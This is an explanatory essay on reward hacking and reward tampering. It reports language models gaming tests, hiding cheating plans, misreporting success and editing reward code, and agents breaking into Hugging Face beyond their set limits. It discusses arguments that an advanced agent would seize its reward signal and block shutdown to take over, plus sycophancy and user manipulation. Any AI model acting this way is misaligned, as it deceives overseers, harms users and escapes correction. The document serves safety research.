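Random errors alone wouldn't explain the fall. If a score were true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, both following a normal distribution, about half of any gain in score would be real, and quality would go on rising. For quality to fall, the policy must be finding some other kind of error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the missing term for language models that serve as judges:

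score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias includes higher rewards for long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be correct. A policy can learn to produce all of these because they raise its reward. Training the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

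More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the achievable improvement by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The formula also implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of M. A larger K risks over-optimisation, and a smaller one wastes some of the data.

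Their theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, which is as unrealistic here as it was in Marklund and colleagues' model of catastrophe. Still, the formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes. These experiments also used a large model in place of people, so they don't capture whatever is peculiar to human judges.

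### Accuracy, checklists and model judges

A more accurate reward model would presumably train a better policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than a hundred reward models, mostly on picking the one good response out of four. The best averaged 84.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, averaged 79.5%. Newer models may well do better.

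Across 113 reward models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with how well a model picked the best of 16 answers, but it was a poor guide to results in reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, and top scorers often failed to improve the policy when they had been trained from a different starting model than the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench doesn't always lead to a better chatbot. It found that a reward model with 7 billion parameters led the policy to write increasingly long answers, while one with 72 billion kept answer length much steadier. Predicting an individual's tastes is even harder. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.37 between its ranking of reward models and how well they did in training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for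 two older benchmarks.

Some developers now replace the single overall score with a rubric, a checklist written for each question. A language model marks every item as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. If the items have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last earns 0.7.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they asked a panel of three more capable models whether the trained model deserved credit for the checklist items it had just begun to get credit for. The table gives the share of these items for which all three rejected the credit.

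| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They sometimes gave full credit to an answer that did only one of the two things an item asked for, counted a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted anything on roughly the right topic.

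A better judge can't correct a bad rubric. After the model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel used the rubric to compare its answers with the original model's, and preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

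Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a likely reason. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to checking whether its content was true or should have been left out. A doctor can list the facts a good answer about chest pain should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing a model might add.

The panel is also made up of language models, so it could miss some of the same problems the judges miss, and each result comes from a single training run. The upward trends are better evidence than the exact percentages. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes about a similar comparison, a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap between them grow.

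### When the users are the judges

A chatbot's users read its answers, act on them and may rate them. Unlike the contractors who compared video clips of the robot, these users are affected by the agent whose reward they help supply.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

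On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In it, OpenAI says that it trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. With the thumbs signal at half weight, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1. At full weight, the flattering one does, 1.5 to 1.4. This can happen even if nobody decides that flattery is good and both signals are fairly accurate about what they measure.

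OpenAI says only that the thumbs data "may have played a part", along with changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. The account doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the change that signal explains.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update largely because of the users' positive response. But if users tend to approve of flattery, their approval in a trial will have the same flaw as their approval in training. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company knew what it wanted. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before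 release and let such problems block a launch.

### Preferences that the agent can change

An assistance game treats θ as fixed, but real agents can influence what people want, or at least what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they love the products.

In an appendix, they model a more extreme case. The agent can leave a person alone, or it can override her behaviour so that she pursues some other reward, Rᵃ, which the agent selects. It believes there is a small probability, ε, that Rᵃ really is what she wants once this has happened. The expected value of overriding her is

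ε × V(Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) × V(R)

where V(Rᵃ) is how well her new behaviour does by the new reward, and V(R) is how well it does by her original one.

Suppose she achieves 6 if the agent leaves her alone. The agent finds a reward so easy to satisfy that her new behaviour scores 10 under it and still scores 5.97 under her original reward. With ε at 1%, overriding her has an expected value of 0.1 + 5.91 = 6.01, so an agent that maximises expected reward will do it, even though it is 99% sure that this makes her slightly worse off. If the new behaviour scored 5.9 under her original reward instead, the expected value would be 5.94 and the agent would leave her alone. The result therefore depends on finding a change that barely lowers her score under the original reward, and an agent with many ways to influence people is more likely to find one.

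Human error makes the problem worse. If the person's mistakes mean that she achieves only 4 when left alone, an agent can raise the total by taking over her decisions, even if it knows her preferences perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet include mental integrity or self-determination, so a designer who cares about these would have to add them.

Gradual changes in taste raise a different problem. Suppose a woman prefers novels to short videos, but after a month of recommendations she would rather watch the videos. She would have rated this change badly beforehand, but she will rate it well afterward. A reward based only on her original tastes would not favor the change, but it would also count against piano lessons that she would come to love. The designer of the two-level scheme, in which a user's satisfaction adjusts the reward, must also choose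 which tastes to use. An uninfluenceable learning process, as *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* defines it, would stop the agent from gaining by steering what it learns, but a designer must still choose which of her tastes it should learn.

### Decisions that people's answers can't make

Someone has to choose whose judgments the reward is learned from. Contractors, doctors and users may disagree, but the Bradley-Terry model will still fit a single reward to their combined answers. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that serves several people with different payoffs. They show that impossibility results from voting theory apply, and that people may have an incentive to mislead the robot. For example, if two housemates want the heating at 19 and 23 degrees and the robot averages their requests, the first can get exactly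 what she wants by asking for 15. Fickinger and colleagues also examine whether people mislead less when they have to demonstrate their preferences through real choices, since a misleading choice then lowers their own payoff.

The designer also writes the question that raters answer, and the question can change their verdict. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a sentence or two of instructions, while ChatGPT's users rated answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, a panel reversed its verdict when the researchers removed its checklist, although the same judges were rating the same answers.

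Designers must also choose a model of human error. Assuming that one answer in ten is random treats a tired contractor's mistakes and a principled dissenter's disagreements the same way. Raising that rate to one in five would reduce the influence of surprising answers on the reward model. However many comparisons are collected, they can't show that a surprising answer was a mistake without a prior assumption about what mistakes look like.

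Finally, someone decides when reward learning stops. In one version of the assistance game, a learning phase is followed by a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone and gets no more evidence about θ. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, which is a good reason not to stop too early. But a reward model that keeps learning after release is trained on feedback from people the agent has already had time to influence.

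## Does a trained agent pursue its reward, the aim behind it, or something else?

An agent that changes its users' tastes is already acting on the source of its own reward. A capable agent may be able to act on the program, sensor or person that supplies its reward, even though the textbook boundary between agent and environment assumes it can't. Whether it would try depends on what it learned to pursue in training, which could be the reward itself, the aim its designers had in mind, or something else that correlated with both.

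### Two kinds of tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides the reward process into the implemented reward function, usually a program on a nearby computer, and the information that program receives about the world. An agent can tamper with either part. The robot that stepped back and forth to collect shaping rewards exploited a flawed reward without tampering with either part.

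Their example of tampering with the reward function is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds only. The reward at each step is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

By mistake, the program starts with *a* at −1 and *b* at +1. If the agent passes the user, she corrects them to +1 and −1. The agent can also flip either number by standing on a particular square. Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks. After the correction, the agent can earn at most 1 per step, by delivering only the diamond. If it instead avoids the user and flips *a*, both numbers are +1, and it can earn 3 per step by delivering everything.

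In a second version, the agent tampers with the input. The reward function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to the lens. It earns the most reward by covering the lens with them and then walking to the goal area. Metoyer puts the free reset action, which set an agent's needs to zero, in the same category.

### The box, the camera and the piece of paper

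Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward even if the designers had specified it perfectly. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain why using a hypothetical magic box that displays an accurate score, from 0 to 1, of how good the world is. A camera reads the score and sends it to the agent as reward.

The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera records. The two numbers have always matched, so ordinary experience doesn't favour either hypothesis. The agent can test which is true by holding a piece of paper marked 1 in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6. If the reward is 1, the first hypothesis is false, and the agent then gets the most reward by controlling what the camera records. The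 state of the world matters only as far as it affects the camera.

Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
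3. It doesn't start out overwhelmingly convinced that the reward tracks the task.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Some available course of action would give it lasting control of the signal.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

The last two make a cheating agent catastrophic. People would switch off an agent that covered its own camera, so a long-term planner would first make sure that they couldn't. Even then, an asteroid or human interference might damage the camera, so the agent could still gain by raising its chance of keeping the signal, say from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. Using energy to do this doesn't lower its reward. Cohen and Hutter conclude that such an agent would compete with humanity for all usable energy and win.

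### How much the agent has to doubt

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. A chess program could explain its rewards with the hypothesis that it is rewarded for winning, or with a much longer one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and could be made to report a win. The first is so much simpler that the program would never test the second, and it is hard to see how it could do so by moving pawns. But the second hypothesis adds little complexity for an agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its work.

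Some invented numbers show how much doubt is enough. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work, a test costs it one step's reward, and control of the camera would raise its reward to 1 for the remaining N steps. If it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p, the test is worthwhile when

p × 0.4 × N > 0.6

An agent that looks 100 steps ahead should run the test only if p is above 1.5%. For an agent that looks 10 million steps ahead, a p of one in a million is more than enough. So the third assumption is weaker than it sounds for agents with very long horizons, as long as the test is safe and the agent loses little reward by running it. This is also why Cohen worries much less about agents that care only about their next few rewards.

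One of the interviewers suggested holding up the paper a few times during training and signalling to the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that if people signalled this by pressing a button, for instance, the agent could revise the camera hypothesis to "reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button", which fits the new data just as well. Enough such tricks might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, a possibility he would like researchers to investigate.

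The sum also depends on the agent calculating its expected reward and acting on the answer, a premise that isn't in the list. A network trained by reinforcement learning does this only if training has taught it to, and critics attack this premise more directly than any other.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Some researchers accept the premise and try to change what the agent calculates. Let F₁ be the reward function installed now and F₂, F₃ and so on the functions installed at later steps. An ordinary reward maximiser compares plans by

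F₂(s₂) + F₃(s₃) + F₄(s₄) + …

where s₂, s₃ and s₄ are the future states. It can therefore gain by changing the later functions. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent able to rewrite its own code should judge every future state by the function it has at the moment:

F₁(s₂) + F₁(s₃) + F₁(s₄) + …

In the grid, F₁ subtracts 1 for the diamond and adds 1 for each rock, so delivering the two rocks is worth 2 per step. Flipping a and delivering everything is worth only 1 per step, so the agent has no reason to flip a.

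However, F₁ is the faulty reward function. If the agent foresees that the user's correction will change its later behaviour, it has a reason to avoid her, because after the correction it would deliver the diamond and keep the rocks out, which earns −1 per step under F₁. Everitt and colleagues find that the best plan for such an agent is to protect F₁ and gather rocks.

They also describe a version of the agent that plans as if F₁ would govern all its later choices, even though it won't. This agent sees no benefit in either avoiding or meeting the user. It passes her on its way, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. But it can't prepare for changes it could have predicted, so it may spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area and then have to take them out again. It also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidents.

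Even this version depends on assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The method also doesn't protect against fake diamonds, which fool F₁ as easily as F₂.

Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to deal with fake inputs by computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has just stuck a picture to its lens still believes the goal area is empty, so it earns nothing. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. A belief that one situation is 90% likely and another 10% might be stored as (0.9, 0.1) in one version of the agent's model and as (0.1, 0.9) in the next. A reward function written for the first version would then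 reward the opposite behaviour.

Another approach lets the agent plan for corrections but not steer them. The agent predicts what reward function the user would have installed if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as walking to her and waiting, and then pursues that function. Misleading her can't change which reward function the agent is trying to predict. The agent may still have an incentive to learn the answer faster, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate her to do so. It may also ignore a real correction that she wouldn't have made under the harmless policy.

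All these designs concern what an agent would gain by tampering if it optimises the objective its designers gave it. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good reward function and whether a trained network ends up with the objective used to train it.

### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents generally won't have reward as their main goal. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. His argument is about policy-gradient methods, which are algorithms that adjust a network's behaviour directly and are widely used for language models.

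The arithmetic of these methods shows what he means. Suppose a robot puts a can in the bin half the time and walks past it half the time. If it bins the can and gets a reward of 1, a basic update with a step size of 1 changes its preferences as follows:

change for binning = 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.5

change for walking past = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

The gap between the preferences grows from 0 to 1, so the robot now bins the can 73% of the time, by the same formula that turns reward differences into choices. The training program uses the reward as a multiplier. The robot may not pursue the reward, since its network may never even receive it as an input.

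In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. While the robot is putting rubbish away, those are probably computations about rubbish, so it becomes an agent that seeks out rubbish and bins it. If it later discovers that a button delivers the reward, pressing the button would train it to press again, and it would then put less rubbish away. A robot that cares about putting rubbish away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, just as someone who loves their family has a reason to refuse an addictive drug.

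Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, in response to the common claim that selecting agents that get a lot of reward must eventually produce agents that want it. If a robot gets reward exactly when a can lands in a red bin, training favours wanting reward, wanting cans in bins and wanting cans near red things to the same degree. Similarly, evolution selected people for the number of genes they passed on, but most people don't make that their goal.

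Mathematical guarantees that an algorithm will find the reward-maximising policy don't settle what a trained agent will pursue. They usually require the agent to try every action in every situation, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise total reward, would take control of its reward signal, but he doubts that real training produces anything like it.

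### What the critics answer

In the first of two replies to Hear This Idea, Cohen says that an agent that has to succeed at a series of unfamiliar video games needs some observation, such as the on-screen score, from which it can learn what counts as success in each game. Whether or not we call that observation reward, the agent treats it as evidence about its goal and can interfere with it. A chatbot that treats "Perfect, that's great" as such evidence could in principle interfere with whatever carries those words to it.

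His second reply is that an agent that isn't trying to get reward is unlikely to get far more of it than any person could. This is less convincing for an agent trained on a single task, since a chess program that tries only to win will collect an enormous amount of reward. Cohen himself says that "it wants to win" and "it is convinced that reward comes from winning" describe the same program. The reply is stronger for an agent trained on a thousand unrelated tasks, because a habit of finding rubbish earns reward in one of them, while a habit of working out what the grader wants may earn reward in all of them. Turner grants that broad training could strengthen reward-focused thinking in this way, but adds that it strengthens competence at the tasks just as much.

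Cohen also thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading. Evolution is slow and can test a behaviour only in living organisms. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A reinforcement learning system with a good model of the world could simulate sperm banks, or their equivalent, and train its policy on them before encountering them. That would remove many of the gaps between what the agent pursues and what earns reward.

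*two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* separates the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure that determines which of its dispositions get stronger. If training ends at deployment, the agent still pursues its target states, but the measure no longer changes its dispositions. In an agent that keeps learning, as people do, both continue to operate. Turner's distinction is therefore clear for a model with fixed weights, but in the continual learners that Sutton and Javed want to build, the reward keeps changing the agent's aims for as long as it runs.

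What a trained agent pursues also depends on the algorithm. Some systems learn to predict reward and choose actions by searching for plans with a high predicted total, so predicted reward plays a direct part in every decision they make. Marklund and colleagues include a perfect optimiser of this kind in their model of catastrophe, and Turner's objection limits how far their theorems apply to trained networks that don't work that way.

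Turner has also changed his mind on one point. In 2022, he asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. In 2025, he wrote that he had not understood how language models change this. They are trained on huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, including text about reward and graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about these from the first step. He considers how often this happens an empirical question.

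### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn an aim that is neither the reward nor the designer's objective. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on many randomly generated levels. The agent received reward only for collecting the coin, which was always at the far right.

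The researchers then placed the coin elsewhere. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. It had kept its abilities but applied them to the wrong aim, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. An agent that fell into a pit would also have missed the coin, but that failure would not suggest that it was pursuing something else.

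The reward function was correct throughout. It gave nothing for reaching the right-hand wall, and it would have given the agent nothing in the new levels. But training can use only the rewards the agent receives. If the coin is worth 10, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right both average 10 per training level, so the training algorithm can't distinguish them by reward. Which one training produces depends on the network's structure and the order in which it learns things.

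Varied training helps because the two aims then lead to different rewards. If the coin is somewhere else in 2% of levels and the agent that runs right misses it in all of them, that agent averages 9.8, while the coin-seeker still averages 10. Langosco and colleagues found that even a small share of such levels made the failure much rarer. But someone has to think of moving the coin, and a household robot's training leaves many similar coincidences in place, including that its designers are always watching.

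In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful afterwards, and the agent then collected keys it had no use for. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, though they were useful only for opening chests.

Cohen regards goal misgeneralisation as a failure of open-mindedness. A better agent would notice that "reach the coin" and "run right" both explained its past rewards, then try one and see what happened. He expects agents that can't do this to be less capable. The trade-off is awkward, because the open-minded agent that avoids this mistake is also the one that holds up a piece of paper in front of the camera. An agent that gets no reward after deployment can't run the test, however open-minded it is.

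### Evidence from language models

Language models often cheat on their tests. Some, for example, learned to make coding tests falsely report success. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that a model trained to reason in writing often wrote out explicit plans to trick the tests. When they penalised it for writing such plans during training, the model learned to leave them out but kept cheating.

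Direct tampering with the reward function is rarer. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. When they then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward, it did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 700. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 attempts. Dishonest habits learned on the easier tasks had therefore spread, though rarely, to a new kind of dishonesty.

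None of these results shows which aim the model learned. A model that rewrites a test might have learned to seek the grader's approval in general, or it might have learned only to make tests pass, which would be closer to what the agent in CoinRun learned. The two models would behave alike on coding tasks but differently elsewhere.

One team tried to create the general aim deliberately. They trained a language model on documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring certain irrelevant features of an answer, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new errors described to it only during testing. So a language model can learn to do whatever it believes its reward model favours, although the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

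Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that it is hard to tell whether an ordinary model pursues the grader's judgement or the intended aim, because both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what was intended. According to OpenAI, telling a model in its instructions that the grader rewards something unusual isn't a reliable test, because the model may not believe it.

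The study solves this by changing the model's beliefs through training. Researchers train two copies of a model, each on one of two matched sets of invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One set might imply, for example, that graders prefer confident reports, and the other that they prefer admissions of failure. Both copies then attempt the same tasks. If the first copy claims success on 40% of the tasks it has failed and the second on 15%, the 25-point gap measures how much the model's honesty depends on its beliefs about the grader. A model that aimed only to report honestly would show no gap.

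This test is much better than counting cheats, but its documents might influence a model in other ways. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described Claude either as a frequent reward hacker or as a model that never hacks, with no examples of hacking. The documents alone could increase or decrease reward hacking, and later ordinary training removed the most serious behaviour. A model can therefore come to act like a character it has read about. Matching the test's two sets of documents reduces this problem, since both are about graders, but text that praises confidence might make a model more confident regardless of who is grading it.

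### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of a large group of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR found that they seemed motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers.

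This looks a lot like what Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predicted, that an agent would investigate where its score comes from and ignore the limits people set. But an evaluation score isn't a training reward. A training reward changes the network so that similar actions become more likely, whereas an evaluation can record a score without changing the network. So if these agents cared about the score, they cared about something that would not necessarily reinforce their behaviour.

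There are at least three possible explanations for the agents' curiosity about the scorer. They may have learned in training that understanding the scorer helps, and carried the habit over to a setting that looked similar. They may treat any score as evidence about what they are supposed to do, which is how Cohen uses the word "reward". Or they may have wanted to complete the assignment and thought they needed to know how it would be judged, as a student asks what will be on the exam. Only the first two explanations are close to pursuing reward.

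The number of agents is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents that exchange messages can copy one another. Seven hundred participants may reflect a few initial decisions. The language models also cheated openly, which doesn't fit Cohen's long-term planner very well. He expects such an agent to avoid visible interference until people can no longer stop it. Agents that get caught interfering look more like products of habit or short-term planning, which makes them easier to correct, though the people at Hugging Face still had to deal with the consequences.

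### Building something other than a reward maximiser

If maximising reward is dangerous, designers can limit how far ahead an agent looks. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its rewards for the next hour. But if it could disable the clock that ends the hour, it would in effect have much longer. He therefore proposes shutting the agent in a sealed room with a human operator and having it care only about rewards it receives before the door opens. The agent might flatter or deceive the operator, but it would gain nothing from what happens outside after she leaves.

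He has also worked on a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst prediction from any reasonably plausible model of the world. A radically new plan will usually look bad under at least one model, and when all plans look bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act instead.

Imitation uses no reward. The system predicts what a person would do and does that. Marklund and colleagues count this as a deontological objective, which judges actions directly rather than by their outcomes. Cohen says he would prefer everyone to stick with imitation, since no person has ever taken over the world and a good imitator wouldn't either. But an imitator learns to do only what people already do.

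Quantilisation is a compromise in which the system imitates only the best of what a person might do. If it samples from the best 1% of her possible actions, it is at most 100 times as likely to take any particular action as a system that simply imitates her. If the imitator gives a disastrous plan a probability of one in a million because it can't rule the plan out, the quantiliser would choose that plan at most once in 10,000 times. If a designer asks for the best trillionth instead, the limit is so loose that the system could choose the disastrous plan every time.

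In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) move further away from agents by proposing a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat a sentence on a web page as evidence that somebody wrote it, rather than accepting or imitating it. It would receive no reward for anything that happens after it answers.

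Such a system could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. When the agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and a simple program blocks it if the estimate is above a set limit. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the program would block an action with an estimated risk of 1 in 200. The designer still has to decide what counts as harm and where to set the limit, so the designer's preferences affect the guardrail as they do a reward function.

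A more serious objection is that people can easily turn a good predictor back into an agent. A company could ask the system which action is most likely to raise its profits, carry out the answer, report the results and ask again. The system would still have no goal of its own, but this loop would pursue profit using all of the system's knowledge. Even if Bengio and colleagues' design removes the reward from the machine, users can still supply a goal through their questions.
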